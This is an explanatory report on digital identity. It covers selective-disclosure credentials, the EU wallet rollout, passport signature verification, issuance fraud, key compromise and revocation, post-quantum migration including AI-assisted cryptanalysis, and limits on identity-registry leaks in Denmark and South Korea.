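| Mobile driving licence | Digest of each detail, plus the phone's public key | Lists of licensing authorities' key certificates | No |
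| W3C Verifiable Credential | Any claims about a subject | The issuer's identifier, often a web address | To fetch a key the verifier has not stored |
| SD-JWT | Digests of the details the holder may withhold, plus any always visible | A web address or key certificate | To fetch a key the verifier has not stored |

### Proving an age without a date of birth

Many shops copy a customer's whole identity document when they only need to know the customer's age. Selective disclosure lets the customer reveal only the detail the shop needs.

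Suppose Ana buys wine. When the authority issued her mobile licence, it included a separate entry, "over 18: yes", beside her name, address and date of birth. It added a random number, called a salt, to each entry, computed a digest of each entry with its salt, and signed the list of digests. At the shop, the reader requests the over-18 entry and Ana approves. Her phone sends that entry, its salt, the list of digests and the signature. The reader computes the entry's digest, finds it in the list, and verifies the signature. The other digests look like random numbers, so the shop doesn't learn Ana's name or birthday.

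The salt is needed because dates are easy to guess. A century contains only about 36,500 of them, so without the salt a shop could compute the digest of every date and look for a match in Ana's list. The salt, a different long random number in each entry, makes that search infeasible.

With selective disclosure, a shop that receives only a "yes" has no stored passport images that could leak. Banks benefit much less, because the law requires them to know a customer's name, address and date of birth.

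The shop still has the list of digests and the signature, and both are the same each time Ana shows the same credential. If she later uses it to give her name to a pharmacy, the two businesses could compare signatures and find out that she bought the wine.

### The European wallet and its deadline

The European Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that will hold credentials of these kinds, beginning with a state-issued digital identity. Under the EU's revised eIDAS regulation, every member state must offer at least one wallet within 24 months of the first implementing rules, which took effect on 24 December 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from Estonia's information system authority (RIA). The deadline is therefore 24 December 2026.

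Most EU governments will miss the deadline for providing a digital identity wallet. In January 2026 the identity company Signicat judged 12 of the 27 member states to be on track, according to Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap*. Only three had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026), and the online tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* still listed three when it was updated on 26 October.

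| Stage on 26 October 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| In production, EU notification pending | Denmark, France, Italy |
| Public pilot | Austria, Cyprus, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Poland |
| Closed pilot | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |

Countries at the same stage can differ widely. Denmark's AltID can already prove a person's age or identity, but it lacks some functions the EU requires. Poland's mObywatel app has nearly 10 million users, and the government has promised to add the European functions by the end of the year. The Netherlands tested the first version of its app on 57 residents of Amsterdam and Nijmegen. Greece's national wallet holds thirteen kinds of document. Hungary also has a working national wallet but has not confirmed that it will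 upgrade it. Ireland opened a test wallet to the public in April. Romania has adopted Germany's open-source software. Sweden plans to put a first version on a test platform in December for organisations, but not yet citizens, to try. Malta was still seeking a contractor this summer. Estonia, which has one of the strongest existing systems, is only in a closed pilot, possibly because its people have less need for another app.

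Latvia had planned a basic release of its EU digital identity wallet for December. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a senior official at the ministry responsible, now expects the release in the first half of 2027 and says that practically no country will meet the deadline. He can be right even though three wallets are in use, because the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

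Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days late. The government confirmed the date in a written answer to parliament, *Umsetzungsstand, Projektsteuerung und technische Ausgestaltung der deutschen EU Digital Identity Wallet* (Bundesregierung, 2026). In September the digital ministry named the wallet "d-you" and announced about 40 launch partners from business, research and administration (BMDS, *d-you*, press release, 2026). The first version will hold the user's digital identity and credentials such as a driving licence. Legally binding signatures, pseudonyms, payments and transfers between wallets will come later. In *Das Soll-alles-können-Projekt* (2026), Viola Heeger and Falk Steiner of the computer magazine *c't* see a real danger that the wallet will flop, partly because users will need the PIN of their identity card. Many Germans have never used that PIN.

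Governments blame the Commission for part of the delay. At a meeting on 6 May 2026, Germany, France, Spain, Poland and others complained of "fundamental problems" in draft rules that the Commission had apparently only just shown them, according to minutes seen by the news site Euractiv. In July the German government was still waiting for specifications for pseudonyms and communication between wallets. But some states were late anyway. Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?* reports that a year before the deadline the Dutch expected to miss it and Bulgaria had not begun work on a state wallet.

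The wallets also have to work together. In one round of tests, 74 per cent of 570 trials between different participants' software succeeded, but only 44 per cent of 101 trials against the EU's reference version did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. These failures matter more than a few months' delay, because a Danish bank that cannot read a Portuguese wallet will ask its customer for a photograph of a passport instead.

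### Could issuers or shops track people?

Critics of digital identity worry that the state will learn where people use it. Whether it does depends on the design. With central matching, as in India's online authentication and Denmark's MitID, the issuer learns of each use. With signed credentials, a relying party can verify the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer.

Germany considered both options for its wallet. In one, the office that issues the digital identity would have opened a secure channel to the relying party for each use, and would have learned who used their identity and when. The government chose signed data because it keeps the office from learning this. It added in its written answer that the central systems store no names, credential contents or usage history, but do hold a pseudonymous identifier for each wallet, its validity status, and the phone's model and software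 version.

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, prefers the secure channel for a different reason. A business that keeps signed data can later prove to others that a customer really presented it, so the data is worth more to a buyer or a thief. The German government replies that the usual software verifies the signature and then passes on the data without it. A business could still keep the signatures. But a thief who stole the signed data would lack the key on the customer's phone, so a relying party that checks for that key would reject the thief.

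To keep businesses from linking a person's transactions by comparing signatures, Germany issues credentials in batches. The wallet uses each credential once, so no two businesses see the same digests or signature. When the batch runs out, the phone has to request more, which could give the issuer a rough idea of how often somebody uses the wallet unless phones refill on a fixed schedule.

A better method, still at the laboratory stage, is the zero-knowledge proof. The phone convinces the shop that it holds a valid signature over "over 18: yes" without showing the signature, so there are no signatures to compare. Germany's wallet will start without this because European governments are still discussing how to do it, and the German government could not give a date.

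Businesses can also ask for more data than they need. In Germany, each business must register what it wants to ask for and why, and the wallet blocks requests for anything else. The registrar checks that the business exists and that its entry is complete, but does not judge whether it needs the data, which the government considers unworkable. Anyone can read the register, so journalists, competitors and data protection authorities are left to notice excessive requests, such as a wine shop asking for home addresses.

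### People without a suitable phone

The German wallet will need Android 13 or iOS 18 or later and a security module in the phone. The government expects more than 80 per cent of mobile devices to meet these requirements, so up to a fifth may be unable to run the wallet. Some people, probably older and poorer than average, have no smartphone.

Another obstacle for the Dutch wallet is that its current version works only for people with a Google account or an Apple ID, because its protections against malicious apps depend on them. The responsible state secretary, Aerdts (2026), told parliament that the government does not intend to require either and will look for a safe alternative before the launch. Aerdts also admitted that the wallet could not stop Google or Apple from blocking a user.

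Governments reply that EU law makes the digital identity wallet voluntary. Estonia will keep its identity card and Mobile-ID, and Dutch organisations that must accept DigiD, the existing national login, will still have to accept it. Keeping these alternatives leaves services open to everyone, but it also leaves weaker checks that impostors can use.

People do not need a phone to hold a signed document. With a passport chip or the code on a posted Aadhaar letter, only the relying party needs equipment to check the signature. If a country printed signed codes on its paper certificates, people without smartphones would have a document check as strong as the one in the digital wallet, though holder binding would be weaker because paper cannot answer a cryptographic challenge. The European project has concentrated on the app, which seems a mistake while so many people will keep using paper.

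### Signatures that nobody verifies

An issuer's signature stops forgeries only if someone verifies it. Figures on how often banks, employers and hotels do so are very hard to find, and the best-documented case, the American border, is not encouraging.

The US State Department began issuing passports with signed chips in 2005 and had issued more than 30 million by February 2009. From 2007 the United States also required chips in passports from countries whose citizens can visit without a visa. But in 2010 the Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers inspect passports, could not fully verify the signatures because it had not put chip readers at every port of entry or built the verification system.

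The department accepted GAO's recommendation to build one, but by July 2011 its border agency had not found the resources, and in January 2014 the agency decided against it. According to GAO, the agency said that other work was more urgent and that the extra security might not justify the cost, given the biometric and biographic checks it already made on foreign visitors. It added that officers could compare the data from American passports with the State Department's records.

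In that last argument, a record check replaces a document check, although a registry that returns the original photograph, as passport records can, gives an officer much more than a name and number. The United States does not hold other countries' passport records, so the argument does not apply to foreign visitors. The agency relied on fingerprints and watch lists for them. Fingerprints would expose a visitor who came before under another name, but an officer has nothing to compare them with on a first visit.

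In February 2018, Senators Ron Wyden and Claire McCaskill wrote to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) that it was past time to use the feature it had required of others (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2018). CBP began verifying the signatures on passport chips in June 2022, seventeen years after the first American chip. It had since validated more than 3 million passports from visa-waiver countries, and the system had contributed to 12 arrests for fraudulent documents (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*). CBP could verify passports from every visa-waiver country except Andorra.

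Twelve arrests in 3 million is one in 250,000. This could mean that forged passports from these countries are rare, or that forgers avoid a border where they expect a check. Either way, the agency seems to have had some reason in 2014 to doubt the benefit of verification at an airport, where an officer also sees the traveller and takes fingerprints. Verification would probably be worth more to a bank that opens accounts online, because it has much less other evidence.

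Verifying signatures on only some documents protects less than one might expect. At the hypothetical bank that receives 1,000 false applications a year, 980 pass the record check after a leak, compared with 20 before. If the bank verifies signatures on 80 per cent of documents and catches every forgery among them, 196 false applications still get through, almost ten times as many as before the leak. The bank would have to verify 98 per cent of documents to get back to about 20. If staff accept documents whose codes won't scan, those could make up all of the remaining 2 per cent, so staff need a rule for them, such as asking the issuer to confirm the document.

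Wallets have an advantage over printed seals because a clerk in a hurry cannot skip the signature check. The German government's remark about how businesses handle signed data implies that common software verifies the signature before anyone at the business sees the customer's details. With a printed seal, the clerk has to scan it with a phone and could skip that step.

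## What a signature does not prove

Suppose Ana's bank now verifies the signature on every document it receives. A valid signature shows that somebody with the issuer's private key signed exactly these data. The bank still has to find out who is presenting the document. It also relies on the issuer to have signed true data, kept its key safe and chosen a signature scheme that will stay secure for the life of the document.

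### Copies

A copy of signed data verifies as well as the original. If a hotel keeps a scan of the code on a guest's Aadhaar letter and the scan leaks, anybody can print the code again and UIDAI's app will accept it. The signed photograph is then the only protection, and it works only if a clerk compares it with the person presenting the code.

A passport chip that holds only signed data has the same weakness. Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, calls the check on those data the baseline security feature of electronic passports. Many states add holder binding by giving the chip its own private key and including the matching public key in the data they sign. The border reader sends the chip a random challenge, as a website does with an Estonian identity card. A chip with copied data can't answer it, because the private key never left the original. ICAO makes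 this feature optional, so an officer can't reject a chip merely for lacking a key.

The key binds the credential to a chip or a phone, and people can lend, sell or lose those. If Ana gives her sister her phone and PIN, every cryptographic check succeeds. The relying party then has to compare the sister's face with the signed portrait, which people do badly. In a 2014 study by White, Kemp and colleagues, Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. Officers with long experience were no more accurate. Software does better in good light, but AI can now imitate a face in a remote check.

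A valid signature also does not prove that the portrait shows only the passport holder. In 2018 a group of German activists obtained a genuine passport with a photograph that blended one member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The state had signed the image, so the signature was valid even though the picture resembled two people. Since May 2025 applicants in Germany can no longer bring in their own picture. The office must take a digital photograph itself or receive one from an approved photographer over a secure connection.

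### Genuine documents and false records

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its investigator had applied for four American passports with counterfeit or fraudulently obtained papers and received a genuine passport each time. One application used the Social Security number of a man who had died in 1965. GAO tried again the next year with seven applications. The State Department identified two as fraudulent and mailed passports for the other five, though it recovered two of those from the post.

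A border officer would have had no way to catch these passports. Their signatures were valid, the investigator's face matched the portrait, and the State Department's records matched the document because they came from the false application. Being able to add or change records in a registry is therefore more useful to an offender than having a copy of it.

The State Department was deceived, but some officials knowingly sell documents. In South Africa, home affairs officials took money to issue genuine passports with foreigners' photographs and South African citizens' names. Courts have sent some of these officials to prison. A citizen may not find out that their name was used until their own application runs into trouble.

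Deception and corruption call for different controls. To guard against deception, an office should check each foundation document with its issuer and search death records before it issues anything. The death records would have exposed the number from 1965. The usual control against corruption is to require two people to approve each file, and it matters a good deal who picks the second person.

Suppose an office has 200 clerks, two of whom take bribes, and an honest clerk notices half of the false files they review. If one clerk can approve a file alone, the corrupt clerks can pass every false file they are bribed to approve. If software picks the second approver at random from the other 199, the chance that it picks the other corrupt clerk is one in 199. Each false file then has roughly an even chance of passing, and the chance that ten in a row all pass is about one in a thousand. The control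 stops almost nothing if the corrupt clerk can choose the second approver. It also does little if the second clerk approves files without opening them, as tired clerks may be tempted to do.

The office also needs a record of who approved what that a corrupt administrator can't edit undetected. One method is to include a digest of the previous entry in each log entry. Changing an old entry changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so hiding the change requires rewriting every later entry. The office regularly deposits the newest digest with an outside body, which can then detect any rewriting of the log up to that point. Estonia protects several state registries in a similar way.

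Such a log doesn't prevent false entries, because it records whatever the clerk enters. But if police later catch the clerk, the office can use the log to identify every file that clerk handled. A clerk who handled 20 files a day for three years, at 220 working days a year, would leave about 13,200 files to re-examine. The office must then trace the documents that other offices issued based on any false ones.

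### Stolen and badly made keys

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company that collapsed in 2011, could not tell which certificates an intruder had signed. It discovered the intrusion in July and quietly revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for Google. Somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The public learned of the intrusion at the end of August, after an Iranian user complained about a browser warning.

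Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found at least 531 false certificates. It could not be sure the list was complete, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder had reached. Revoking the false certificates one at a time was not enough, so browser makers rejected everything DigiNotar had ever signed. This also hurt honest users, and the Dutch government asked Microsoft to hold back the update in the Netherlands for a week while officials replaced the certificates on government websites.

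Passport authorities limit this kind of damage by changing keys often. ICAO recommends that a state sign passports with each key for no more than about three months, so a stolen key casts doubt on three months' passports rather than ten years' worth. The master key that certifies those keys can stay offline. On the web, browser makers responded to DigiNotar and similar cases with public logs of certificates, which let website owners check for certificates they never requested. Identity documents have no equivalent, and publishing a list of every passport would create a privacy problem.

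In 2017, Czech researchers found that the chips in Estonia's identity cards had been generating weak keys, so someone with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one without stealing anything. The fault affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The researchers estimated that working out a key would cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 each, all the keys would have cost $15 billion, but an intelligence service could have afforded a single minister's key.

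The government announced the problem on 5 September, within days of learning of it, and closed public access to the directory of public keys. It prepared an update that made the cards generate new keys based on elliptic curves instead of RSA. On the night of 3 November it suspended the old certificates. Nearly half a million cardholders had updated by the end of March 2018, most of them over the internet, and the state then revoked the certificates of the rest. It found no misuse of the flaw.

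The repair worked because Estonia could replace the keys without replacing the cards. Holders who had signed up for Mobile-ID could use it as a backup, but many had not, and the queues at police offices were long. A state with a similar fault in its passports would have to print new passports.

### Withdrawing a credential

A signature stays valid after the holder has lost the card, so a relying party also needs to know whether the issuer has revoked the card. In March 2014 two passengers boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 with stolen Austrian and Italian passports. Both passports were already in Interpol's database of lost and stolen documents, but according to Interpol, no country had checked them against it after they were reported stolen and before the flight departed.

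Relying parties have three common ways to learn of a revocation.

| Method | Age of the information | What the issuer learns | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer about each credential | Seconds | Who is asking about whom | No |
| Download a list of revoked credentials every day | Up to a day | Who downloads the list | Yes, between downloads |
| Accept only credentials that expire after a day | Up to a day | That the holder's phone has renewed its credential | Yes, until the credential expires |

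Fresher information generally means less privacy. A bank about to lend a large sum has a reason to ask the issuer directly, and its customer probably expects that. A wine shop checking a customer's age does not need to know about a phone lost an hour ago, and the state should not know about the purchase.

Revocation lists can be small. An issuer can assign each credential a numbered position in a list of bits and change that bit from zero to one when it revokes the credential. A list covering ten million credentials takes up 1.25 megabytes. But two shops could compare position numbers to recognize the same credential, just as they could compare signatures. If the issuer prevents this with single-use credentials, each one needs its own position, and issuing them in batches of 50 increases the list to about 62 megabytes before compression. A shop with a decent connection can still manage that,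 but it is harder for a mountain border post with a poor one.

Short-lived credentials remove the need for revocation lists. They work on phones that are online most days, but they will have expired on the phone of a traveller who has had no signal for a week. They cannot be used for paper certificates or passports.

### Ten years of trust

A passport issued in December 2026 may be valid until December 2036, and border officers will need to trust its signature scheme until it expires. If somebody learns to forge such signatures in 2032, they could make a passport that appears to date from 2026. Border officers would then have to distrust every passport signed with that scheme or ask the issuing states about each one. Old signatures are easier to deal with than old encrypted files, which an adversary can collect now and read later. Once the last passport signed with the old scheme has expired,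 nobody needs to accept that scheme.

The public record for breaking RSA rose to 896 bits in September 2026, when Weis (2026), an Anthropic researcher, announced in *RSA-896* that he had used Claude to factor a number that cryptographers had long used as a challenge. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) puts the work at ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of computing on a single graphics processor, and explains that Claude adapted existing software.

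Aadhaar codes carry 2,048-bit signatures, and ICAO recommends at least that size for RSA keys that sign passports. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the number factored in the September record. The record took thirty processor-years, so a 2,048-bit number would take about a trillion processor-years, or about a million years on a million processors.

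The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method, and two other events of 2026 make that assumption less safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a defence against future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher from outside that branch of cryptography, needed about 60 hours and $100,000. The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July after confirming the result. No identity document used HAWK, and finding the weakness during review was much better than finding it after a state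 had put the scheme on millions of chips.

On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so a software update that keeps the same scheme would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

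Neither statement names the affected schemes. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the unconfirmed reports, several of which point to 256-bit elliptic curves. One comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he trusts that a widely used curve was "broken". He warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They may call a scheme broken when an attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical.

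If the reports are right, they matter more to passports than the RSA record does. Many states sign passports with elliptic curves, and *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025) notes that the challenge a passport chip answers also depends on them. Estonia's cards moved to a 384-bit curve in 2017, which probably leaves more margin, but outsiders can't calculate how much, as they can for RSA, until somebody publishes the attack.

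### Moving to quantum-resistant signatures

Governments were already planning to replace both RSA and elliptic curves, because a large enough quantum computer would break them. NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. It discourages the old schemes after 2030 at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and forbids them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). A presidential order requires federal agencies to move signatures on their most important systems off the old schemes by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The EU's roadmap asks for high-risk uses to move by the end of 2030 (*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, 2026).

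These dates may already be outdated. On 3 December NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up "aggressively", and has promised an earlier timetable.

Even the October dates are hard to meet for passports. States would have had to switch by the end of 2025 to have no ten-year passport with an old signature in circulation after 2035. NIST's rules don't bind other countries' passport offices, but any deadline would require them to switch ten years earlier if their passports last ten years. Master keys need attention first because their certificates must stay valid longer than the passports that depend on them. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) gives the same advice for any certificate valid for more than ten years.

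Hornek describes a system in which each state manages its own keys, with no common root, so ICAO can't order a switch to quantum-safe signatures on a single day. Borders will have to read old and new passports side by side for at least a decade. ICAO's *Quantum Safe Mechanisms for the Document Issuing PKI and Passive Authentication* (2025) reports investigations of the threat and of ways to migrate, and in 2026 ICAO still called its work preparatory. INCERT, a Luxembourg public agency, is building a prototype. Eurosmart, an industry group, wrote in 2021 that the migration would take decades, according to Biometric Update's *Thales joins PQC4eMRTD project to protect travel documents from quantum computing attack*. The industry sells the chips, so it has some interest in urging an early start, but the migration can't finish quickly because passports last ten years.

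The main technical obstacle to post-quantum signatures is their size. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, while one under ML-DSA, NIST's main new standard, is 3,309 bytes at a middle security level, according to *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026). In *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (2026), a discussion on NIST's forum, Bo Lin points out that contactless passport readers can be as slow as 106 kilobits a second and exchange messages of at most 256 bytes. At that speed the new signature takes a quarter of a second to read. This is tolerable because the chip's face image is several times larger, but chips may need more memory and processing power, according to the Secure Identity Alliance's *Preparing for Post-Quantum Cryptography in Identity Documents*.

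The new schemes also have a shorter track record than the old ones. ML-DSA relies on lattice mathematics, and on 30 November Anthropic published research that it said lowers "our long-term confidence" in the kind of lattices such schemes use. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged the research interesting but no threat to anything in use, and NIST remains confident in its standards. The Secure Identity Alliance suggests considering hybrid signatures, in which the issuer signs the same data under an old scheme and a new one. If the reader requires both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes. The hybrid adds 64 bytes, which seems worthwhile given what AI found in 2026.

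Printed documents are harder to move to quantum-resistant signatures than chips are. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes, so a 3,309-byte ML-DSA signature does not fit in one. Smaller ML-DSA signatures fit but leave little room for a photograph. HAWK appealed largely because its signatures were much shorter, and other compact schemes have yet to finish NIST's process. Until one does, states that want such signatures on paper will have to print several codes or leave out the portrait. Leaving out the portrait would bring back the copying problem, because paper has no key of its own.

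## Protecting registries and recovering after a leak

A state can issue better documents to people whose details have leaked, but it can't get the details back. Han Chang-min, a South Korean lawmaker, said in October 2026 that a leaked resident registration number is practically impossible to recall and that the harm can last for years (김, 2026, *주민등록번호 유출, 최근 6년간 505만건 넘었다*). The state can still make the next leak smaller and the stolen data less useful.

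### Limits and alarms

The simplest protection for a registry is a cap on how many people each client can look up. A firm with 2,000 customers could have a limit of 100 lookups a day, enough to check every customer about once a month. A thief who took over its account for ten days would get at most 1,000 records. In Denmark in September 2026, a small company's account made more than 14 million lookup attempts in ten days.

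A cap works before anybody has noticed a problem. It is inconvenient for firms with irregular needs, such as an insurer that has just bought a rival and wants to check all its new customers at once. The insurer would have to ask for a higher limit in advance, and somebody at the registry would have to judge the request. Caps also protect less when the client is large, because a bank with a million customers needs a high cap.

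Alarms can catch misuse of a large client's account by detecting odd patterns, such as an unusually high rate of failed lookups. More than a third of the September attempts matched nobody. If about 2% of lookups normally fail when a firm checks its own customers, an alarm set to go off at 20% would have sounded within seconds. The monitoring that Denmark added afterwards stopped the November breach at 11,000 people.

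False alarms take up staff time. If each day a rule wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 1,039 Danish companies with access, an office of roughly 14 people would have to check about ten extra cases a day. The registry could avoid that work by cutting off suspicious accounts automatically. This would inconvenience a telephone company but would be dangerous for a hospital at night, so the registry should probably use automatic cut-offs for telephone companies and call hospitals instead.

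Before the breach, Danish controls concentrated on who could connect. According to a presentation from Datafordeleren, the state platform that distributes register data, the CPR office approves each client's computer system separately, the system must connect from network addresses registered in advance, and access expires. These controls stop a thief who has only a stolen password, but not one who controls an approved computer. CPR-administrationen's *Resultatplan 2026*, the targets it agreed with its ministry, set seven equally weighted goals. Two concerned clients' checks on their own staff and one concerned purchasing routines, but none limited companies' lookups.

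### Shorter answers and fewer copies

When a Danish company looks somebody up, it normally receives the person's name and address. The register could instead return only a yes or no on whether the submitted details match, as the US Social Security Administration does. A thief would then need to have the data already, but could still test guesses, so the service would also need a limit on lookups and should not reveal which detail was wrong.

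But many firms consult the register because a customer has moved. An insurer that gets a "no" learns that its address is out of date, but doesn't learn the new one. The registry could forward the insurer's letter, which would be slow and expensive, or give full answers only to firms that show they need them. The second option is more practical, though most firms will claim that they need them. However, some clients want less data. Danish authorities asked for more choice over which details they receive from Datafordeleren, and CPR-administrationen planned to provide it.

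None of this protects the copies that clients keep. Datafordeleren lets only public authorities download whole files, while private firms have to query it live. Clients that rely on live queries can't work when the connection fails. They also need fresh data, but at the start of 2026 the register updated the platform only once a day. Near-real-time updates were one of the seven goals for the year and would remove one good reason for keeping a local copy.

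Old copies are the easiest data for a registry to delete. *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Latvia's road traffic agency confirmed in August 2026 that hackers had taken data from payment receipts going back to 2008. The receipts contained identity numbers, number plates and some addresses. If the receipts were spread evenly over the years, keeping only the last seven years of them would have reduced the number stolen by about 60 per cent. The number of people affected would have fallen by less, because drivers pay repeatedly.

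Since 2014, South Korea has barred organisations from handling resident numbers unless a law specifically allows it. Many online services instead use "connecting information", a code derived from the resident number that identifies the same person across services. From January 2027, four months earlier than planned, firms must store the code and the number separately, according to 이데일리's *주민번호·CI 분리보관 앞당긴다…잇단 해킹에 내년 1월 조기 시행* (2026). Separate storage helps only if an intruder who reaches one store cannot easily reach the other.

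The restriction has not stopped the leaks. *Over 5 mil. resident registration number records leaked in Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports more than 5.05 million exposures of resident numbers in 130 cases that regulators dealt with between 2021 and September 2026. The National Center for the Rights of the Child, a public body, had the largest total, about 1.16 million. Some people's numbers probably leaked more than once, so fewer than 5.05 million people may have been affected. The overall total also leaves out three of the 130 cases because nobody could establish their size, partly for lack of logs, according to 김.

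### Logs that citizens can read

Estonians can log in to a state website and see which public bodies have consulted their records. This mainly deters insiders, because an official who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity knows the neighbour may find out.

Denmark's register has a more limited version, which shows people which organisations subscribe to updates about them. Each month, 30,000 to 40,000 people use the service that shows their register entry. At that rate, 10,000 to 13,000 people would have looked during the ten days of the September breach. Had the page listed individual lookups, most of them might have seen a small company they had never dealt with, and a few would surely have complained.

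Readable logs create problems for lawful users. The police need to hide or delay entries about their investigations. A log also reveals things about the person it covers, such as dealings with an addiction clinic or a debt collector, so it becomes another database worth stealing.

### New numbers for some South Koreans

South Korea began letting people change their resident registration numbers after huge leaks in 2011 and 2014. In 2015 its Constitutional Court ruled that the law had to give people some way to do so. The scheme began on 30 May 2017, and a committee under the interior ministry decides each application (Jo, *Three Years Since Resident Registration Number Change Implemented*). The new number keeps the date of birth and the digit for sex.

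People applying to change their resident registration numbers typically cite financial loss or a threat to life, and 44 per cent were victims of voice phishing, or telephone fraud, according to Yoon in *Sharp Increase in Resident Registration Change Applications*. A leak alone is not enough, and the committee says a vague fear of harm is not grounds for a change (차, 2026, *개인정보 유출 잇따르는데…주민번호 변경신청은 32% 줄어*).

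By May 2020 the committee had decided 2,088 cases and changed more than 1,500 numbers, so it approved at least seven in ten. But few people apply. Asia Economy's *Identity Theft Leads to Changing Even ○○○○○○* counts 9,318 requests from June 2017 to August 2024, 1,064 of them because of identity theft. The total is about one request for every 5,500 inhabitants, though the government thinks thieves have obtained the numbers of 80 per cent of the population.

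*사기·해킹에 주민번호까지 바꾼다...변경신청 3년 새 2배* (박, 2026) reports, from ministry data beginning in 2023, that applications to change a resident registration number because of fraud or hacking more than doubled in two years. Total applications fell in 2026 even though large leaks continued, from roughly 186 a month in 2025 to about 126 a month between January and September, or 1,133 over the nine months. The committee attributes this to a fall in voice phishing. The strict conditions and the work that follows a change may also deter people from applying.

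People in South Korea who change their resident registration number have had to visit every financial firm they deal with to update it. From 2027, one visit should be enough because the other firms will receive the change automatically, according to 이데일리's *이름·주민번호 바꿨다면…금융사 1곳만 방문해도 개인정보 일괄 변경* (2026). In August the government still had to revise the rules for this (The Korea Times, *Name, resident number changes to automatically apply at all financial institutions*, 2026).

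### New numbers for all Danes?

On the day Denmark announced the September breach, the digital minister, Christina Egelund, said it was too early to tell whether anyone would get a new CPR number (Jyllands-Posten's *Minister efter orientering* (2026)). Three days later she said she wanted the security review to establish first whether the system could be made safer (B.T.'s *Digitaliseringsminister varsler snart nyt om CPR-systemets fremtid* (2026)). By late November she was promising to modernise the whole system and tighten the requirements for access, but she noted that society benefits greatly from being able to exchange some information easily. The ministry expects to finish the review before Christmas (Jyllands-Posten's *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget* (2026)).

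Changing even one person's identity number can disrupt their access to services and records. In Denmark, people who change their legal sex receive a new number, and in November 2024 the organisation LGBT+ Danmark complained about the consequences. The following month the CPR office wrote to all organisations that take its data. Its letter, *Offentlige og private aftagere af data fra CPR skal kunne håndtere skift* (2024), describes computer systems that had rejected the new number as invalid, refused the person a service, or failed to show some or all of their earlier records. Some of these problems were temporary and some were not.

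The register properly links the old number to the new one, moves the person's data across and notifies its clients the same day. The failures occur when each client then has to link the numbers in its own systems. Ten years after Denmark first allowed these changes, the office reminded clients that they must be able to make this link.

Across a whole population, even a small failure rate affects many records. If each of Denmark's 5.9 million residents had records at 20 organisations and one link in a thousand failed, about 118,000 records would be lost or misdirected, including some medical records.

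The notices that make the links possible also contain both the old and the new number. If everyone received a new number, the register's notices would together amount to a table for converting old numbers into new ones, and many organisations would hold parts of it. A thief who had the September list and got hold of that table could replace the old numbers on the list with the new ones.

Even without such a theft, the new numbers would soon begin to leak. The South Korean cases average about 880,000 exposures a year, or 1.7 per cent of the population. If each exposure affected a different person, about a sixth of a newly renumbered population would be exposed again within ten years.

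### Treating the number as public

The alternative is to keep the existing numbers and make sure nobody gains anything by knowing one. After the breach, a professor said Danes must stop thinking of CPR numbers as secret (Rønn, *Professor*, 2026). The head of Prosa, a union for IT workers, asked why the country should have such a problematic number at all.

Sweden's population registry is largely open, and anyone can ask the tax agency for another person's number unless that person's details are protected. Most adults prove who they are with BankID, an app that holds a private key. Swedes still suffer identity fraud, often because criminals talk them into approving a login, but a leaked list of Swedish numbers would contain little that a thief could not already get from the tax agency.

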